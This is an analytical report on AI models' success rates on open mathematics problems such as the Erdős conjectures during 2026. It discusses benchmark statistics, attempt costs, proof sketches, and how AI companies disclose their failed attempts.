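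Two successes are too few to give a precise rate. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.4 to 10.2 per cent. The cost per resolution could then be about $3,000 to $84,000. By the same method, a model that resolved none of the 68 could have a true rate of up to 5.3 per cent, so the scores alone are not enough to conclude that GPT-6 Astra was better than the others.

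Repeated runs are more convincing evidence that the models differ. Epoch AI later had GPT-6 Astra try the same conjectures again, and it resolved #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four. Every other model failed on both, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

### Problem #1

Erdős called problem #1 "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and was probably the oldest of his problems still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, because every total from 0 to 15 comes from exactly one selection. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number, N, can be in such a set of n numbers.

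A set of n whole numbers from 1 to N has 2ⁿ subsets, whose sums all lie between 0 and nN. The sums must all be different, so N cannot be much smaller than 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Moser raised this lower bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. The powers of two meet the condition with N = 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best construction before 2026, by Tom Bohman, reduced N to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ.

Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets in which N is smaller than that fraction of 2ⁿ. The model built these sets from a sequence of n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) whose determinants approach zero.

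The proof does not give the size of set needed for a particular fraction, although Bloom thinks a little more work would probably provide it. It also does not determine how small N can be, because a gap remains between the new sets and the limit that Erdős and Moser found. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural.

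### More money and more attempts

Epoch AI's further attempts used the same version of GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the software. The benchmark run and these further attempts together resolved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
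| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and resolved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each resolved conjecture.

These results show that the model's chance of success was not the same for every conjecture. It succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3 per cent, on the 61 conjectures it tried repeatedly. If every attempt had that chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts at #74 would be about one in seven million. Tao's picture of low walls and high cliffs fits much better, with #1, #548 and #571 somewhere in between. The model may still be able to solve some of the conjectures it never solved. It failed in all 172 attempts at them, but its average chance per attempt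 could be as high as about 2 per cent.

Bloom could judge only how difficult a problem appeared, and #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, turned out to have a short solution. The conjecture states that if n is at least k, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree with k points. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops.

The proof counts the ways to put the n points in order and then mark a point joined by a line to the first. A graph with m lines has exactly 2m(n − 1)! such ways. If some tree with k points is missing from the graph, induction shows that there are at most (k − 2)n!. Then m is at most (k − 2)n/2, which contradicts the assumption. Bloom found the proof surprisingly short and elegant, and he considers the proof for #571 the most difficult of the five.

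The costs of the individual successes also give a rough estimate of the model's score under other limits. With $200 per attempt, for example, four of the six attempts at #74 and two of the four at #126 would have succeeded within that limit, so the expected number of successes is 4/6 + 2/4, or about 1.2.

| Limit per attempt | Expected number resolved in one attempt each | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
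| $100 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| $200 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| $300 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| $500 | 2.6 | 3.8% |
| $1,500 | 3.2 | 4.7% |

The estimates are crude because the software settings varied and the model may adjust its pace to its budget. The last two rows may be too low, since some failed attempts may have stopped before they reached those limits. If one success in any number of attempts is enough, the score is 5 out of 68, or 7.4 per cent. The same version of the same model could therefore score anywhere from 0.5 to 7.4 per cent, depending on the rules.

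Moalla and colleagues measured the effect of repetition more systematically. Their system, h1, works much like the simpler version of AlphaProof Nexus, with the model summarising what it has learned after each rejected proof. They ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 times on each of six Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus had already proved, then compared their results with the published results for the simpler version, which used the same model.

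| Attempts allowed per statement | Success rate of h1 | Success rate of AlphaProof Nexus, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 36% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% |
| 6 | 83% | 76% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% |

h1 appears almost twice as good with one attempt, but the two are nearly equal with ten. An AI system had already proved all six statements, which is why the rates are high and why the rates do not apply to open problems in general. The rate for h1 levels off at five out of six because all 16 of its attempts on #125 ended when Lean timed out. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus solved that problem half the time. A failure in a Lean test may therefore come from the software rather than the mathematics.

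An "attempt" also has no standard length. Successful h1 attempts took up to 1,123 rounds of summarising and up to 95 hours of working time, so a rule of one attempt per problem does little to limit effort without a cap on money or time.

For a given budget, one long attempt can be better than several short ones. On the five problems other than #125, single attempts reached a success rate of 82.5 per cent at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three attempts, which stopped as soon as one succeeded, needed $202 to match or exceed that rate. With more money, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

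The instructions also affected the results. With a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. The detailed instructions included not giving up just because a problem was open, which fits what Price and Barreto had noticed when they wrote their prompts. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this variation by using the same published software for every model.

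### Why 3 per cent in September is not close to 1 or 2 per cent in January

GPT-6 Astra's score is only slightly higher than the rate Tao gave in January, but it comes from a harder set of problems. Tao was describing a list with many easy questions, and AI had solved mostly those. Bloom left the easy questions out, and eight months of AI attempts had already removed many of them from the list of open problems.

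Aletheia's run in December 2025 allows a fairer comparison. It must have included nearly all of the 65 problems in the benchmark, but its 13 correct answers were all to other problems. On almost the same problems, the number of correct answers therefore rose from zero in December to two in September, or five with the extra attempts.

The choice of problems has a large effect even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, but with h1 it settled 8 of 236 statements that Formal Conjectures listed as open, or 3.4 per cent. The two tests differed in software as well as in the difficulty of the problems. One of the eight statements is a weaker version of #138, which concerns the van der Waerden number W(k). This is the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The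 model proved that W(k) grows faster than 2ᵏ, while Bloom's conjecture is that it grows faster than cᵏ for every constant c.

The Lean requirement also lowers the September score. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument depends on published theorems that Lean's library lacks. The unit distance proof is an extreme case, at 1.2 million lines of Lean. Writing it out once would cost $360 at GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), assuming ten tokens per line. A model that found this proof during the test would therefore have scored nothing for it.

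A model also gets no credit for important progress short of a full solution. If it proved that one of the conjectures implied a famous unsolved problem such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer, but the benchmark would count it as a failure.

### The position in late 2026

The first scores went out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, a quarter of the total. Many of the solutions came from a large OpenAI release that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release presented results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model. The 17 solutions are not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's two, because they include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help.

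The published solutions will also make the benchmark harder to use. As far as developers have disclosed, none of the models that Epoch AI had tested by late October were trained on data from after June 2026, so they could not have learned the answers. A model with more recent training data could have learned them, and Epoch AI would have to leave out the conjectures solved before that model's training ended. Only 51 of the 68 conjectures were still unsolved at the end of October.

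*Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that 645 problems on the whole Erdős list were open on 17 October, but that count was already too high. The database behind it had recorded only one newly resolved problem since 9 September, so it did not yet include OpenAI's October results.

Monthly totals from the same database are a poor measure of what AI can do. Its maintainers marked 28 existing problems as resolved in January 2026, 8 in March, 22 in April, 3 in June and 14 in September. The higher total in January doesn't mean that AI was most capable then, because the totals include human solutions, the easiest problems were solved first, and each new solution had to wait for someone to check it.

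Tao's January judgement about the median Erdős problem no longer holds, because people and AI systems solved a quarter of the much harder problems Bloom selected within about three months. In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on such problems as "real but still fairly uncommon", which also soon became too cautious.

By 2 December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) could describe the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Less than two weeks earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. But even when a system can solve a problem, any particular attempt may not be likely to succeed. GPT-6 Astra needed three attempts to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture, even though the proof it found is short.

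## Do AI companies now say how many problems they failed to solve?

Epoch AI ran the test of GPT-6 Astra itself, so it could count the model's failures. When a company tries its own unreleased model on open problems, outsiders know only what the company tells them. The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about its results on four occasions in 2026.

| Occasion | Problems attempted | Cost | Prompts | Failures |
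|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | 10 | Not given | Patterns and examples | All attempts published |
| Unit distance problem, May | "A collection" of Erdős problems | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Ten results, August | Not given | About $2,000, either in total or for each problem | Not given | Not given |
| 372 results, October | About 4,000 | An average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | For ten results | A total only |

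### First Proof

For the first round of First Proof, in February, the organisers set ten unpublished research problems and allowed a week to solve them. A company that took part could not hide how many problems there were, even if it announced only its successes. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the organisers themselves also tested AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

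OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published every attempt on 14 February. It first thought six were probably correct. By 20 February, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it had conceded that the proof for problem 2 was wrong. Based on expert feedback, it thought at least five others had a high chance of being correct, and several more were still under review.

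Readers could therefore examine the failed proofs as well as the good ones. But the success rate of five out of ten reflects several versions of the model and some human help. The model was still in training, and an early version solved two of the problems before later versions solved the others. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The Sociable notes that this work with experts drew scrutiny, because First Proof's rules require all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

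Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the four systems together solved seven of the ten problems in the refereed second round, and that the best single system solved six or seven. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the best system sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges to produce a wrong answer. Williams, another organiser, complained that many citations were missing.

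First Proof also has a public track, which anyone can enter with an AI-assisted proof. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, by aichats, explains that entrants must supply a complete transcript of their exchanges with the AI and a record of the resources they used. OpenAI's February submission would not have met these requirements, because it described only typical prompts and gave no cost.

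### The unit distance problem and the August results

When OpenAI (2026) announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May, it said it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". It did not say how many problems were in the collection or what happened with the others. One success would be a rate of 10 per cent if the collection had 10 problems, but less than 0.2 per cent if it had 600. The disproof is equally important either way, but a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on another problem would want to know the success rate.

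OpenAI published the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning and a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. It made the chart after experts had verified the proof, so the chart covers a problem that OpenAI already knew its model could solve. The success rate on that problem can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole collection.

On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten mathematical problems, some from theoretical computer science, that had all been open for at least ten years. Three of the problems came from Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes the release as a 249-page collection of manuscripts, with the model's own accounts of its reasoning and complete Lean proofs of all ten results. OpenAI thus gave strong evidence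 that the results were correct, but did not say how often the model had failed.

OpenAI also gave a cost, but the wording is ambiguous. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems would cost roughly $2,000" at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. This could mean $2,000 for all ten, but in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, took it to mean less than $2,000 for each. He pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. He considered the release fairly transparent but wanted to see the prompts.

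Three weeks later, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2 per cent. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who writes as Persiflage, thought the number plausible but did not know how close the source was to OpenAI, and allowed for confirmation bias. A reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have plenty of unreleased results, in which case ten would undercount its successes.

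The missing number greatly affects the cost. If OpenAI did try 500 problems, and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole effort cost $1 million, or $100,000 per solution, on Willison's reading that each success cost $2,000. If $2,000 was instead the total for all ten successes, the effort cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution.

### What the advisory group recommended

OpenAI described its attempts somewhat better in September, when it announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying it tried its new model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and "a few other high-impact problems". Six of the seven prize problems were open at the time, so readers could tell that OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the six, but they did not know what the "few" others were.

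The next announcement gave less information. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* stated that the same model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but OpenAI had not yet published the results.

By then more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which argued that AI companies were undermining the point of doing mathematics by racing to solve problems. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided to form an independent group instead, and OpenAI agreed. That group is the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. Hairer (2026) writes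 in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements.

The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. For companies that continue, it recommends publishing the following with each result:

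- the name of the model and the prompts
- a summary of the model's reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- an explanation of how the company came to use AI on that problem

A company that releases many results at once should also publish a document explaining how it chose the problems and stating how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve. Limiting the count to problems of comparable difficulty stops a company from raising its success rate with easy problems, or from excusing a low one by adding hopeless ones. This limit is hard to apply because the difficulty of an unsolved problem is a guess. Bloom thought the Erdős–Sós conjecture was hard enough for his benchmark, but it turned out to have a short proof. A company could also follow the advice by reporting only the number of failures, without naming any of the problems its models failed to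 solve.

### How far OpenAI complied in October

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted AGMAI and drew on its recommendations. OpenAI followed some of them only in part.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Declined |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
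| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published them for ten |
| Give the time and estimated cost | Gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Provide Lean proofs as far as possible | Provided complete ones for 42 per cent |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own on GitHub, while exploring alternatives |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number attempted, about 4,000 |

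The biggest improvement over August was having a total for the problems attempted. OpenAI's announcement mentions statistics on the attempts without giving this number, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) both attribute a figure of about 4,000 to the company. By subtraction, the model made no publishable progress on roughly 3,600 problems.

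Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3 per cent, but this includes partial results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI defined a result as either resolving an open problem or making substantial progress on it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Counting only the full solutions lowers the rate to about 5.9 per cent.

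| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

Some of the results in the last row may be partial, since a proof checked in Lean may cover only a special case of the problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the Lean statements matched the original problems. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

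OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but early error counts mostly reflect how much experts have read so far. An error in one manuscript can also affect others that build on it. One of the most important manuscripts, on Hilbert's tenth problem, concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

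The release made it clearer what an attempt involved. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. One exception was the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume that the proof took far more than the average of three hours.

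They convert that average into very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. This estimate covers only the results OpenAI published, so it leaves out the cost of the failures. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost would be about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result and about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

### Why 9.3 per cent cannot be compared with January's figure

The October rate is several times the one to two per cent that Tao gave in January, but the ratio does not measure how much AI improved. January's figure mainly concerned GPT-5.2 Pro, which anyone with a subscription could use, while October's came from a model that OpenAI began training on 28 August and had not released.

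The problems were also different. Tao was describing the Erdős list, which includes many easy questions. OpenAI chose about 4,000 problems from across mathematics and theoretical computer science, and Leech and colleagues describe them as major ones. They cite an AI-generated ranking, according to which the results include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The average problem on OpenAI's list was therefore probably harder, which would make 9.3 per cent more impressive than a direct comparison with January's figure suggests.

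The definition of success has the opposite effect, because Tao was counting solutions, while the October figure includes substantial progress and results that no outside expert had yet checked.

Even OpenAI's own success rates are hard to compare. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement implied a success rate of 45 per cent, nearly five times the rate in October. A company could produce such a difference by trying easier problems, spending more on each one or counting successes differently.

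### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind published more about its failures than OpenAI did in May or August. Feng and colleagues reported how many of Aletheia's answers were wrong, and Tsoukalas and colleagues reported how many statements AlphaProof Nexus attempted. Both teams were testing a system on a whole list, so the number attempted was a natural part of the result.

When Anthropic announced in July that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, it disclosed the cost and some of the prompts. Willison notes that the company spent $100,000 on tokens and that one prompt ruled out "low hanging fruit". He found that OpenAI's release a few days later left out the prompts, among other things.

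The same questions are harder to apply to Anthropic's work in mathematics, where Levent Alpöge has guided Claude closely. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) describes the announcement of that proof as partly a record of their interaction. Calegari could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing, but assumed both played a part.

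A record of the computing used and the ideas Alpöge supplied would be more useful here than a count of the problems Alpöge and Claude had tried, which would not settle that question. In a long collaboration, a person may drop an approach, return to it months later and combine it with another, so there is no obvious number of attempts.

### The case for publishing failures

Even a large and careful survey of published work can give a misleading impression if the failures are missing. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. These preprints contained 717 records of named open problems. An AI model labelled 510 of those records (71 per cent) as fully resolved, based on the authors' descriptions and without checking the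 proofs.

Jin and colleagues do not present 71 per cent as a success rate. It would be a very poor estimate of one, because people seldom write a paper about a problem that they and an AI model failed to solve. OpenAI's October model was probably stronger than any model these authors could use, yet it made publishable progress on only 9.3 per cent of the problems it tried.

Knowing how often AI attempts fail would help people budget for them. Abouzaid told Scientific American that he worried that grant proposals would come to include large budgets for buying tokens from technology companies. A research group planning such a budget needs to know what a typical solution costs, including the cost of failed attempts.

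A list of the roughly 3,600 problems that the October model failed to solve could also save effort. A group with a similar model could skip those problems, or give them much more time than OpenAI did. But a single run of a few hours is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, and the list would soon go out of date as models improved. The list might be more useful as a test for later models.

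Besides getting no reward for reporting failures, companies risk worse headlines if they do. In February, when OpenAI and others attempted a fixed set of problems, Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In August, when OpenAI announced only successes, SiliconANGLE's headline was that its model had solved ten long-open problems. The model had also improved in between, but a headline about ten successes out of 500 would have sounded much less impressive.

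Competition is another likely reason. OpenAI has said it began work on the Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that two of them had been resolved. A list of attempted problems could likewise help rivals choose what to work on. A company may also want to try the same problems again with its next model before anyone else does.

A better argument against publishing the failed proofs themselves is that thousands of plausible but wrong proofs would burden the few experts able to check them, and some might end up in the training data of later models. Neither this nor the worry about competition applies to publishing only a total, because a total doesn't reveal which problems were tried and doesn't require experts to check any proofs.
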